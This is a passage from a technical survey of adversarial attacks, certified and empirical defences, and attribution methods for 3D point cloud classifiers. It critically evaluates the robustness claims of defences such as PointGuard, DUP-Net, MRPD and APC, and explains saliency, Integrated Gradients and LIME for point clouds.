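The evidence for the defences described so far is experimental, so a new attack may still defeat them. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. PointGuard, a certified defence that Liu, Jia and Gong introduced in 2021, classifies many small random subsamples of the cloud and returns the category with the most votes.

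The guarantee follows from the fact that most small subsamples miss a small number of altered points. If a cloud has n points, an attacker changes r of them, and each subsample contains k points, the share of subsamples with no altered point is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The classifier receives exactly the same input for these subsamples as before, so their votes stay the same. Only the remaining share, 1 − q, can change. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the leading category A to the runner-up B. If p_A and p_B are the original vote shares, A still wins whenever

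p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q)

If a classifier votes over random 16-point subsamples of a 1,024-point cloud, a vote of 80% for "chair" and 20% for "stool" gives "chair" a lead of 0.6. With 22 altered points, about 29.5% of subsamples contain at least one of them. The attacker can then reduce the lead by at most 0.59, so "chair" wins wherever the altered points are placed. With 23, the possible reduction rises to 0.61 and the guarantee fails. Larger subsamples weaken the guarantee because each is more likely to contain an altered point. With 64 points per subsample, the same vote would protect against only five altered points. Smaller subsamples give a stronger guarantee for a given vote, but 16 points contain little information about an object's shape, so the lead may shrink.

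In practice, PointGuard estimates the vote shares from a limited number of random subsamples, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. PointCert avoids this uncertainty by using a fixed rule to divide the cloud into separate groups, each with one vote. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, and moving a point affects at most two. Suppose 100 groups cast 70 votes for "chair" and 20 for "stool". Each affected group can reduce the lead of 50 by two, so the prediction remains "chair" after any 24 additions or deletions, or any 12 moves.

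An adaptive attack cannot break such a guarantee, because the proof already assumes the worst possible changes. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of altered points, while most shifting attacks move hundreds of points, or all of them, by tiny amounts. Sun and colleagues point out this restriction in an early certified method. Voting is also slow. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that average over many altered copies of a cloud need 100 to 10,000 runs of the network per object.

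### Adaptive attacks on two early defences

Sun and colleagues tested whether DUP-Net and another early defence, GvG-PointNet++, could withstand an attacker who knew how they worked. Both had looked strong in their original evaluations because part of each defence blocked the gradients that the attack needed.

DUP-Net's outlier filter hinders gradient-based attacks because it either keeps or deletes each point, an operation with no useful gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore applied the filter at every step of the attack, treated that step's selection as fixed, and passed gradients through the remaining points. The upsampling network is differentiable, so it needed no special treatment.

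| Part of the system that the Carlini-Wagner attack targets | Accuracy of DUP-Net | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean clouds) | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the upsampling network | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| The complete defence | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net roughly doubled the movement that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 5.4% even when each coordinate could move by no more than 0.01.

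GvG-PointNet++ tries to detect altered parts of the cloud by predicting the object's centre from each local patch. The network discards the features of patches whose prediction is too far off. The original test attacked only the final classification. Sun and colleagues added a term to the attack that kept the centre predictions accurate while it changed the category, so the network would retain the altered features. Under the tightest L2 limit they tested, this lowered accuracy from 25.2% to 7.5%. They also tried disturbing the centre predictions so that the network would discard too many features to recognise the object. With a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, this attack reduced accuracy to zero.

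These experiments show that accuracy against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is almost useless for predicting accuracy against one who knows it. They do not prove that every purification method fails.

### A benchmark for attackers with limited knowledge

In practice, an attacker may have neither the classifier's weights nor any information about its defence. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The attacker may know the type of network but not its weights, and uses a separate PointNet to make adversarial clouds. The benchmark then tests eight classifiers trained on ModelNet40 on these clouds. Of its eleven untargeted attacks, one adds 100 points, one removes 200, and nine shift points by up to 0.16 per coordinate.

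Ji and colleagues also proposed hybrid training, a form of adversarial training that divides each category's training objects into equal parts and attacks each part differently. Each object in one part gains 200 points, each object in another loses the 300 points with the highest saliency scores, and each object in a third receives PGD shifts of up to 0.20. The classifier then trains on the altered and clean clouds together. Their full defence combines hybrid training with outlier removal and surface reconstruction.

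| Defence | Published average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.06% |
| Outlier removal | 75.19% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| All three components combined | 83.45% |

The published averages for the undefended and fully defended networks include clean accuracy as well as accuracy under each of the eleven attacks. Without the clean results, they fall to 65.0% and 83.1%. The improvement is still large, and it extends to attacks that hybrid training does not use. For example, average accuracy under L3A, a shifting attack, rose from 52.0% to 77.0%.

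The figure for hybrid training alone is less certain. For four of the eight networks, the published results under two of the attacks match those for IF-Defense to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error. Those four networks also score only 39% to 54% against PGD, compared with 77% to 81% for the others, even though PGD is part of the training.

The averages also include attacks that hardly transfer. Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack left the undefended networks with 86% to 89% accuracy, so no defence could improve much on that. Under PGD, the most damaging attack for most of the undefended networks, the combined defence raised average accuracy from 21.9% to 73.9%. This is good evidence that the combined defence protects against transferred attacks that don't take it into account, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

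### 3D-ANC

Huang and colleagues' 3D-ANC defence is designed to keep the categories well apart inside the network. A classifier's final layer compares the object's feature vector with one direction for each category. 3D-ANC sets these directions so that the angle between every pair is the same and as wide as possible, which is about 91.5 degrees for 40 categories. Training can rotate the whole arrangement but cannot change the angles. An extra loss pulls each object's features towards the average for its own category and pushes them away from the nearest average for another category. The defence also runs statistical outlier removal before classification.

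Across five attacks on ModelNet40, the defence raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 78.8% for PointNet, from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN and from 47.5% to 77.3% for PCT. It was much weaker against the Shape-Invariant attack, with accuracy of 53.0% for PointNet, 28.4% for DGCNN and 24.6% for PCT.

The paper reports no adaptive attack, and some of its ordinary attacks were weak. Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack succeeded every time in their own targeted tests, but the version used here, which had a fixed distance penalty instead of searching for the best one, left undefended PointNet with 64.4% accuracy. Replacing the final layer, without any adversarial examples in training, accounts for 38.1 of the 39.3 percentage points gained on PointNet. Wider separation could produce real robustness, but a new final layer and loss could also make the gradients less useful to standard attacks. An attack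 aimed at the feature directions, with the outlier filter included, would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs one, 80.9% is best read as accuracy against standard attacks.

### Prompt distillation

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MRPD, a method that starts from a large network that compares point clouds with text descriptions of the categories. MRPD keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a few additional input vectors, called prompts, with ten for the point cloud and three for the text.

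Features from three other networks guide the training: an image network, a stronger point cloud network and a text network. The image network takes depth pictures of the object, in which small 3D shifts are expected to mostly disappear. Training adjusts the prompts to bring the defended network's features closer to those of the three guides. For each object, MRPD uses only the guides that rank the correct category among their top few. The guides are not needed after training, so classification takes no longer than before. Gu and colleagues present the method as an alternative to adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation to generate, but their training data include clouds altered by PGD.

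The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40. In the last column, the attacker makes the clouds on PointNet++ and transfers them to MRPD.

| Attack | No defence, white-box | Adversarial training, white-box | MRPD, white-box | MRPD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.99% | 89.95% | 90.52% | 90.52% |
| PGD | 63.82% | 88.01% | 89.14% | 89.55% |
| Perturb (shifted points) | 0.00% | 68.15% | 80.79% | 77.84% |
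| KNN (shifts that keep neighbours close) | 51.86% | 85.70% | 87.88% | 84.52% |
| Added points, Chamfer penalty | 0.04% | 68.60% | 81.36% | 73.10% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 0.00% | 56.81% | 68.31% | 54.62% |
| AOF (smooth, low-frequency shifts) | 0.00% | 54.74% | 54.86% | 36.22% |
| 200 points removed | 53.04% | 72.45% | 78.32% | 83.51% |
| AdvPC | 0.00% | 32.62% | 39.99% | 26.42% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 21.10% | 65.89% | 72.58% | 65.72% |

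Gu and colleagues used standard attack code with its default settings and did not design an attack against MRPD. PGD was too weak to be very informative, as it lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only seven percentage points. The undefended network also classified clean objects poorly, so some of MRPD's advantage comes from better classification in general.

In the last two columns, six of the eight transferred attacks lowered accuracy more than their white-box versions did. This is suspicious because an attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one without them, since the first can use the second's examples. Under AOF, MRPD's accuracy was 54.9% when the attacker had the weights and 36.2% when the attacker did not. The transferred clouds may contain larger changes, or the white-box attacks may have stopped before finding the most damaging ones. Either way, 72.58%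 is too high an estimate of robustness to a determined white-box attacker. The adversarially trained network shows the same pattern under AOF, with 54.7% accuracy in the white-box test and 38.1% in the transfer test.

### Wavelet purification

Li and colleagues' PWAVEP repairs the point cloud without any training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as a signal on the resulting network. A change that moves neighbouring points in the same direction has a low frequency and bends the shape smoothly, while one that moves them in different directions has a high frequency and resembles fine surface noise. Li and colleagues argue that attackers who want to stay unnoticed favour high-frequency changes, because these distort the overall shape less for the same amount of movement.

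A wavelet transform separates a point cloud's low and high frequencies while keeping track of where on the object they occur. PWAVEP scores each point by how strongly its high-frequency part affects the classifier's loss and by how unusual its spacing is. It deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and, for the next 9%, sets the most influential high-frequency component to zero. It then converts the signal back to coordinates.

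The tests of PWAVEP covered five attacks designed to be hard to see. On ModelNet40, undefended PointNet classified at most 5.3% of the attacked objects correctly. With PWAVEP, accuracy ranged from 66.5% under HiT-ADV to 83.8% under *Eidos*, while accuracy on clean objects fell by about one percentage point. PWAVEP needs gradients from the classifier, and replacing them with estimates from the classifier's outputs lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 points on PointNet++.

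None of the main experiments includes an attack optimised through the purifier. An attacker who understood the defence could put more of the change into low frequencies and accept a more visible distortion. AOF already does this, but it was not among the five attacks tested. The reported accuracies therefore apply to attackers who aim for invisibility and do not expect wavelet filtering.

### Counter-perturbation

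APC also repairs the cloud, but with a trained network. For each point, the network takes in the coordinates of the nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole object, and outputs a small displacement. Adding these displacements to the attacked cloud gives the purified one. APC trains on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, learning to make the purified cloud match the clean one in both its coordinates and the classifier's internal features. It has 0.2 million parameters, about 7% of PointNet's size, and runs once per object.

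Jung and colleagues first trained separate versions of APC, each on a single attack. On ModelNet40, these versions averaged 86.2% accuracy against the attack used in training and 74.8% against the others. They then trained the final version on three kinds of attack: ordinary shifts, shifts that preserve the shape, and deletions. Its average accuracy over eleven attacks was 84.7% for PointNet, 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN, compared with 6.0% for undefended PointNet.

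Jung and colleagues describe the setting as white-box, but that does not establish that the attacks passed gradients through APC as well as the classifier. Their result for DUP-Net gives some indication that the comparison was not demanding. DUP-Net scored 84.8% under the shifting attack, almost the same as the 84.5% that Sun and colleagues measured when they attacked PointNet alone, and far from the 0.0% they measured when they attacked the complete defence. APC consists largely of ordinary network layers, so an attacker who has it could easily calculate gradients through it. The 84.7% would count as robustness to an adaptive attacker only if the attacks used those gradients.

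### How vulnerable current classifiers are

The table compares the results on ModelNet40. Ranges show the spread across classifiers, and the worst result is the lowest accuracy for any one classifier under any one attack.

| Defence | Average accuracy under attack | Worst result | Attack designed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' combination | 83.1% | 70.1% | No |
| 3D-ANC | 77.3% to 80.9% | 24.6% | None reported |
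| MRPD | 72.6% white-box, 65.7% transferred | 26.4% | No |
| PWAVEP | 76.6% to 85.9% | 66.5% | None in the main experiments |
| APC | 83.4% to 84.9% | 75.4% | Not established by the white-box label |

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack is more informative than its average across attacks. Even the lowest accuracy may overstate robustness, because different attacks can fool the classifier on different objects. A stricter test would count only the objects that the classifier labels correctly under every attack.

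Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Adversarial training averaged 25.3% in the 3D-ANC experiments and 76.1% in the APC experiments, both on PointNet, and 65.9% in the MRPD experiments. The networks, training attacks and test attacks all differed, so a new defence can look much better or worse depending on how well the baseline is set up.

Without a defence, current classifiers, from PointNet to newer designs such as CurveNet, offer almost no resistance to an attacker who has their weights. When the attacker has to transfer examples from another network, their accuracy averages 65.0% in Ji and colleagues' benchmark. Defences raise this figure substantially if the attacker does not plan for them. Against attackers who do, measured accuracy is zero for DUP-Net, between zero and 7.5% for GvG-PointNet++ under the two limits described above, and 16.1% to 47.0% for adversarially trained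 PointNets. The newer defences may do better against such attackers, but accuracies of 70% or 80% against standard attacks are not evidence that they do.

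## Attribution from gradients and from pooling

Several of the attacks and defences above rely on ranking points by importance. HiT-ADV deforms regions where saliency scores are high, and hybrid training deletes the 300 points with the highest scores. Attribution methods supply such rankings. Some, such as LIME and Shapley values, delete parts of the cloud and record how the output changes, which requires running the network many times. Methods that take the scores from the features entering the pooling step, or from the gradient of the output, need less computation.

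### Counting the features that a point wins

PointNet's critical set is already a crude attribution, in which critical points score 1 and all others 0. A point that supplies fifty of the pooled maxima therefore ranks no higher than a point that supplies one. Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Critical Points ++*, replaced this with a count:

count(i) = number of features for which point i has the largest value

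Zheng, Chen and colleagues had already ranked points by the same count in *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), to compare it with their own score. Barring ties, one point supplies the maximum for each feature, so PointNet's counts add up to 1,024.

Points that win nothing all score zero. To rank these as well, Levi and Gilboa proposed a continuous version that adds up the sizes of a point's features:

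sum(i) = |h₁(xᵢ)| + … + |h_K(xᵢ)|

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, present the same formula under the name Feature Based Interpretability. For the four-point cloud used earlier to explain max-pooling, the scores are:

| Point | Features | Critical | Count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | Yes | 2 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 | Yes | 1 | 1.1 |
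| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | No | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | No | 0 | 1.0 |

The sum ranks C above B, although deleting B affects the prediction and deleting C does not. Levi and Gilboa intend the sum to show a point's potential to contribute, and C would take over feature 2 if B were missing, or feature 1 if A were. The ranking is wrong as an account of a single prediction, but it may be a better guide to what happens when many points disappear.

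They also want neighbouring points to have similar scores. The yes-or-no score cannot achieve this, because somewhere on the object a critical point lies next to a non-critical one. If the two are 0.05 apart, the score jumps from 0 to 1 over that distance, and denser sampling makes the jump steeper.

To compare methods, Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of the points of each ModelNet40 test object, highest scores first, and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that the method was better at identifying the points that the classification depended on.

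| Ranking | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.65 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 51.66 |
| Plain gradients | 61.95 | 50.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.51 | 41.38 |
| Sum of features | 39.20 | 41.05 |

The sum was also the best method on two further networks, but LIME beat it on DGCNN. Part of the sum's large lead on PointNet comes from ties in the gradient rankings. Once every point with a non-zero gradient has been removed, the remaining points are tied and are removed in random order. A method's score on this test therefore depends on how sensibly it orders the unimportant points, as well as on how well it finds the important ones.

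Tan and Kotthaus's objection to critical points, that more layers follow the pooling step, applies equally to the count and the sum. If the final layers ignored feature 1, point A would still get full credit for having its highest value. The scores are also the same for every category, so they cannot show why a network classified an object as a stool rather than a chair.

Feature values can be a poor guide to a point's importance in networks that mix in information from neighbouring points. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these values in PointNet and PointNet++. In PointNet, most of a point's features are near zero, and the large ones mark points that matter. In PointNet++, the points with larger features were not the ones that should have been critical, and summing each point's features did not select a sensible subset. Levi and Gilboa did not include PointNet++ in their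 deletion test.

#### Cost

Levi and Gilboa report 0.003 milliseconds per cloud for the sum, 6 to 15 for a plain gradient and 40 to 80 for Integrated Gradients. They describe the sum as at least three orders of magnitude faster than other methods. But the 0.003 milliseconds is the same for all four networks, so it evidently leaves out the run of the network that produces the features. This omission matters little if the network has to classify the cloud anyway, since the features are then already available. Li and colleagues timed the whole procedure on DGCNN and got about 10 milliseconds for the sum and 50 for one pass of Zheng and colleagues' gradient score, a difference of about a factor of five.

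#### Scores under rotation

Levi and Gilboa also used the sum to study rotation, by turning the test objects and measuring how much each point's score changed. In LGR-Net, a network designed to ignore rotation, scores changed by 1% on average and accuracy was 91.1%. In PointNet, they changed by 2,873% and accuracy was 59.1%. Three other networks fell between these two, and those with smaller score changes had higher accuracy. These results link stable scores to robustness, but the percentage mostly reflects the size of the features. If rotation made all of a network's features ten times larger, the scores would change by 900% but the points would keep the same ranking.

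### Plain gradients and guided backpropagation

Gradients, which tell an attacker how to move the points, can also serve as attributions. Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020), in *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, brought three gradient methods from images to 3D data. The simplest is the plain gradient,

Gradᵢ = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

where F is the network's score for a category and xᵢ is one input number. It takes one forward and one backward pass.

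Each point has three coordinates, so the method returns three numbers per point, which the analyst must merge into one. Suppose the gradient at a point is (3, −4, 0). The sum is −1, the sum of absolute values is 7, and the length is 5. If the axes are rotated so that the first one lies along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (5, 0, 0), and all three results are 5. Only the length does not depend on the choice of axes. However, it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a point that supports the category from one that counts against it.

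With max-pooling, a point that is not the maximum for any feature receives no gradient, because the derivative of a maximum is 0 for everything except the largest input. This also affected the gradient attacks. Levi and Gilboa prove that if a network like PointNet has N points and F features, with N larger than F, at least N − F points have a gradient of exactly zero. With 2,048 points and 1,024 features, that is at least half the points. The theorem does not apply to the usual 1,024 points, but many still get zero because other points are the maximum for several features each, as the step sizes in Liu and colleagues' attack suggested. In the complete PointNet, a point can also receive some gradient through the alignment networks. DGCNN showed a milder version of the pattern, with low gradients in places such as the base of an airplane's wing.

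Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through the network. Most layers end in a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient if its input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the gradient if the gradient itself is negative. For example, if a ReLU had an input of 2 and receives a gradient of −3, the ordinary rule passes on −3 and the guided rule passes on 0. This removes influences that would have lowered the score and usually gives a cleaner picture. However, the result is no longer the derivative of the score, so it does not predict how a small movement of the point would change the score.

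### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero even for an input that the prediction depends on. Suppose a category score depends only on the heights a and b of two points, A and B, and equals 8a + 4b up to a ceiling of 3:

F(a, b) = min(3, 8a + 4b)

With a = b = 0.5, the formula gives 6, so the score is at its ceiling. Small movements of either point don't change the score, so both gradients are zero, even though the score would be 0 if both heights were 0. This effect, called saturation, is common in confident predictions, where the probability of the chosen category is already close to 1.

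Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids the problem by looking at more than the final input. It starts from a baseline x′ that is supposed to contain no information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, let the baseline be a = b = 0. The score reaches the ceiling halfway along the path. The gradients are 8 for A and 4 for B in the first half and zero in the second, so their averages are 4 and 2. Multiplying these by the distance of 0.5 gives an attribution of 2 for A and 1 for B.

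The two attributions add up to 3, exactly the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Gupta and colleagues call this property completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but a point's attribution need not equal the effect of removing that point. If only B moves to height 0, the formula still gives 4 and the score stays at 3, yet B's attribution is 1. IG divides the total according to how each point affects the score along one particular path.

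In practice a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a fixed number of steps. Gupta and colleagues used 50.

For point clouds, completeness suggests merging each point's three coordinate scores by adding them. If a point has scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.3, and the total over the whole cloud is unchanged. The sum also does not depend on the direction of the axes, because it is the dot product of the point's displacement from the baseline and the average gradient. Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.9 and loses both advantages.

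IG also reduces the effect of max-pooling. A point that supplies the maximum for no feature in the final cloud may supply one earlier on the path, when all the points are in different positions. Its score is certain to be zero only if it supplies no maximum anywhere on the path.

### What the maps look like

Gupta and colleagues computed attribution maps of ModelNet40 objects for a PointNet++ with 90.2% accuracy. Plain gradients gave higher scores to edges and corners than to flat surfaces, but the maps were quite noisy. Guided backpropagation gave more even maps and highlighted distinctive parts, such as the stand of a television or the tap of a bathtub. IG gave the clearest maps, with high scores along corners and edges and low scores on flat surfaces.

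These descriptions suggest that a fairly small part of the cloud holds most of the attribution, but Gupta and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure how sparse the attributions are. Their numerical result on sparsity concerns the weights of a different network, Voxception-ResNet, which works on a grid of small cubes. They removed about 95% of its 13.8 million weights, and after one further round of training its accuracy was 87.2%, down from 87.8%. Having many dispensable weights does not imply that a network's predictions depend on few points.

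The grid network also gives an idea of how much the representation affects the map. Its plain gradients were much noisier because a grid, unlike a point cloud, includes empty space, and many empty cubes received high scores. Multiplying the gradient by the input removed these scores, since an empty cube has the value zero.

### The choice of baseline

For an image, the usual IG baseline is a black picture. The nearest equivalent for a point cloud is to set all coordinates to zero, which puts all 1,024 points at the origin. The path from this baseline to the object is a series of shrunken copies of the object that grow to full size. If the training objects were all of standard size, the network was trained on few, if any, of these smaller copies.

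The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) then becomes the point's position relative to the origin. If two points have the same average gradient along the line to the origin, one at a distance of 1 scores ten times as much as one at 0.1. A point at the origin scores zero, however much the network relies on it. Points on the stem of a lamp therefore tend to score lower than points on the rim of its shade because they are closer to the origin, regardless of the classifier. Any measure of concentration calculated from these scores, such as the Gini coefficient, is also affected.

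Li and colleagues report in a footnote that PointNet classifies 1,024 points at the origin as a guitar with 99.2% certainty, so the origin is not free of information either. If F is the probability of "guitar" and the network recognises a real guitar with a probability of 95%, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 0.95 − 0.992 = −0.042. Taken together, the points of a correctly classified guitar would seem to count slightly against that classification.

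Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, criticises the common image baselines on similar grounds. Black, zero and random pictures look uninformative to people, but the network may disagree. Another proposal gives each pixel the colour farthest from its actual one, and the result still shows the outline of the object. Tan instead chooses the input that leaves the network most uncertain:

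B = the input x that maximises H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here p(x) is the list of category probabilities for x, and H is their entropy. With 40 categories, the entropy is highest when each has a probability of 2.5%. For each network, gradient ascent is run once to find an input that maximises H, and that input is then used for every prediction.

Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only certain columns determined the answer, so the correct attributions were known. IG came closest to these attributions when the baseline was near the point of maximum entropy. For handwritten digits the correct attributions are unknown, so Tan substituted a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods. The best baseline again nearly coincided with the entropy maximum for two networks, while for two others it moved in the same direction but did not match as well.

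The comparison with other baselines was less one-sided. The test replaced highly scored pixels and measured how much the network's uncertainty rose. On a fully connected network for digits, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321, and no other baseline exceeded 0.274. On a convolutional network, its better version scored only slightly higher than the zero baseline (0.542 against 0.531), and on a larger network for colour pictures, plain Gaussian noise did slightly better (0.451 against 0.445). The test also favours Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, because it took the replacement pixels from that baseline and measured entropy. *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (Tan, 2025) extended the comparison to pictures of cars.

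All of these tests used tables or images. Point clouds add a difficulty because their points have no fixed order, yet IG has to pair each point with a baseline point. For example, suppose two points lie on a line at 1 and −1, F is the larger coordinate, and the baseline has the same two positions. If each point is paired with the baseline point at its own position, both attributions are 0. If the pairs are swapped, the point at 1 gets an attribution of 1 and the point at −1 gets −1. A baseline with all its points in one place avoids the problem, since every pairing is the same. One could search for the single location at which PointNet is most uncertain, which would be the counterpart of the version of Tan's baseline that gives all pixels one value.

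### Moving a point to the centre instead of deleting it

Zheng and colleagues start from a direct definition of a point's contribution, the rise in the loss when the point is missing:

contribution of xᵢ = J(cloud without xᵢ) − J(cloud)

Calculating this for every possible group of points is impractical, and deletion has no gradient, so they move points to the centre instead of deleting them. They argue that the outer points of an object define its shape and a point at the centre adds almost nothing, so moving a point there should have about the same effect as deleting it. To check this, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points from one cloud in each pair and moving the same points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

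The score follows in four steps.

1. Take the median of each coordinate as the centre c, so that outliers hardly affect it, and let r be the distance from the point x to c.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss in the outward direction, ∂J/∂r = ∇ₓJ · (x − c) / r. This merges the three coordinate gradients into one number that does not depend on the axes.
3. A small movement δ towards the centre changes the loss by −δ ∂J/∂r, so −∂J/∂r is positive for a point whose removal should hurt.
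4. Replace r by ρ = r^(−α), which grows as the point approaches the centre. The slope with respect to ρ is −(1/α) r^(1+α) ∂J/∂r. Dropping the constant 1/α gives the saliency score

s = −(∂J/∂r) · r^(1+α)

Zheng and colleagues set α = 1. For a point 0.8 to the right of the centre, where the loss has gradient (−0.5, 0.3, 0), only the outward component counts, so ∂J/∂r = −0.5 and the score is s = 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. A point with the same ∂J/∂r at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.02, one sixteenth as much.

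If α were 0, the score would be −r ∂J/∂r, a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the point moved to the centre. This resembles single-step IG with the centre as baseline. Setting α = 1 multiplies the score by another factor of r, which favours outer points further. Li and colleagues criticise the score for this reason. They found that the highest-scoring points form tight clusters in the corners of objects, and that these clusters are similar for networks with very different designs. A score that depends so little on the network is unlikely to describe what the network relies on.

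The guitar result is less of a problem for Zheng and colleagues' method than for IG, which moves every point when its baseline is at the origin. Zheng and colleagues move only a limited number of points to the centre, and in a max-pooling network the points left on the surface still supply most of the maxima.

### The dropping experiment

To test the score, Zheng and colleagues deleted up to 200 of 1,024 points. Deleting one point can change the importance of others, so they removed the highest-scoring points five at a time and recalculated the scores after each round. One round was enough for the lowest-scoring points. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40.

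| Network | Random points deleted | Highest scores deleted | Lowest scores deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87% to 89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88% to 90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89% to 91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

For PointNet they also deleted points in order of how many pooled features each one supplied, again recalculating as they went. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, so the count identified many of the important points, but fewer than the gradient score did. The gap was wider on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into point clouds, where accuracy was 80.0% with the count and 49.2% with the score. With 600 points deleted, PointNet still classified more than 80% of the ModelNet40 objects correctly when the points were chosen at random, but almost none when they were chosen by gradient score.

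The deleted points tended to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp, and people also mistook some of the remaining clouds for other objects. The network's error in those cases is hardly a fault, since the deletion removed the information that identified the object. When Zheng and colleagues used PointNet to choose which points to delete, the resulting clouds also caused many errors in PointNet++ and DGCNN.

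The paper recommends deleting low-scoring points to clean up noisy clouds, citing the gain from doing so. However, finding these points requires already knowing the correct label, because the loss J includes that label and points with negative scores are those that count against it.

Zheng and colleagues found that DGCNN lost the least accuracy. They conjecture that it relies more on the cloud as a whole and less on particular points, because its layers combine local and global information. This is an early form of the idea that spread-out attribution is associated with robustness, but they did not measure the spread. Alternatively, their score may be worse at finding the points that DGCNN relies on. They checked only on PointNet that moving a point to the centre works like deleting it, and in DGCNN, deleting a point also changes its neighbours' features.

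Later results for the same score differ considerably. Zheng and colleagues reduced their DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2% by deleting 200 points, but when Li and colleagues deleted 500 using a 20-round version, their DGCNN's accuracy was 79.9%. Fewer rounds and a differently trained network may account for some of the gap. In the same comparison by Li and colleagues, deleting 500 points by the sum of features reduced accuracy to 75.1%, so that score did more damage with less computation. Li and colleagues caution that in all such tests, accuracy may also fall because the remaining cloud no longer looks like anything in the training data, even if the deleted points contributed little to the original prediction.

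## Attribution by removing points or parts

Most attribution methods that delete or alter parts of the point cloud need only the classifier's output, so they also work on classifiers that have no gradients. But the user must decide what it means for a point to be absent.

Removing one point at a time reveals little, because the shape barely changes and, under max-pooling, a neighbour with similar features usually takes over from the missing point. Points matter in groups, but a cloud of 1,024 points has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, too many to test. Most methods therefore divide the cloud into regions, which reduces the number of subsets to about 4.3 billion with 32 regions and 65,536 with 16.

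Suppose a chair has three regions, and the network gives these scores for "chair" when only some of them are present:

| Regions present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Legs | 4 |
| Back | 2 |
| Seat | 0 |
| Legs and back | 8 |
| Legs and seat | 6 |
| Back and seat | 3 |
| All three | 8 |

Removing the seat from the complete chair does not change the score, but removing it when the back is already missing lowers the score from 6 to 4. The seat's contribution therefore depends on which other parts are present, and the attribution methods handle this dependence differently.

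### LIME for point clouds

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a classifier's behaviour around one input with a linear formula. Tan and Kotthaus, in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs* (2022), adapted it to point clouds:

1. Choose starting centres by farthest point sampling and group the points with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. The standard setting is 128 clusters.
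2. Make 1,000 altered clouds by deleting a random selection of clusters from each.
3. Run the classifier on every altered cloud and record the score for the category under study.
4. Give more weight to altered clouds that lack fewer clusters.
5. Fit the formula g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_C z_C to the recorded scores, where zᵢ is 1 if cluster i is present and 0 if it is absent.

The coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of cluster i, and a negative value means the cluster lowers the category's score. For the eight versions of the chair, with equal weights, the best fit has coefficients of 5.25 for the legs, 2.75 for the back and 0.75 for the seat, with φ₀ = −0.5. It predicts 8.25 for the complete chair, close to the true score of 8, and 4.75 for the legs alone, where the true score is 4. Giving more weight to nearly complete chairs moves the coefficients towards the effects of removing one cluster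 from the complete chair, which are 5, 2 and 0.

Tan and Kotthaus tested the method on PointNet with 1,000 ModelNet40 objects. They first compared the formula's predictions with the network's scores on the altered clouds. The formula, which sums separate contributions, explained about a third of the variation in the scores (weighted R² = 0.346).

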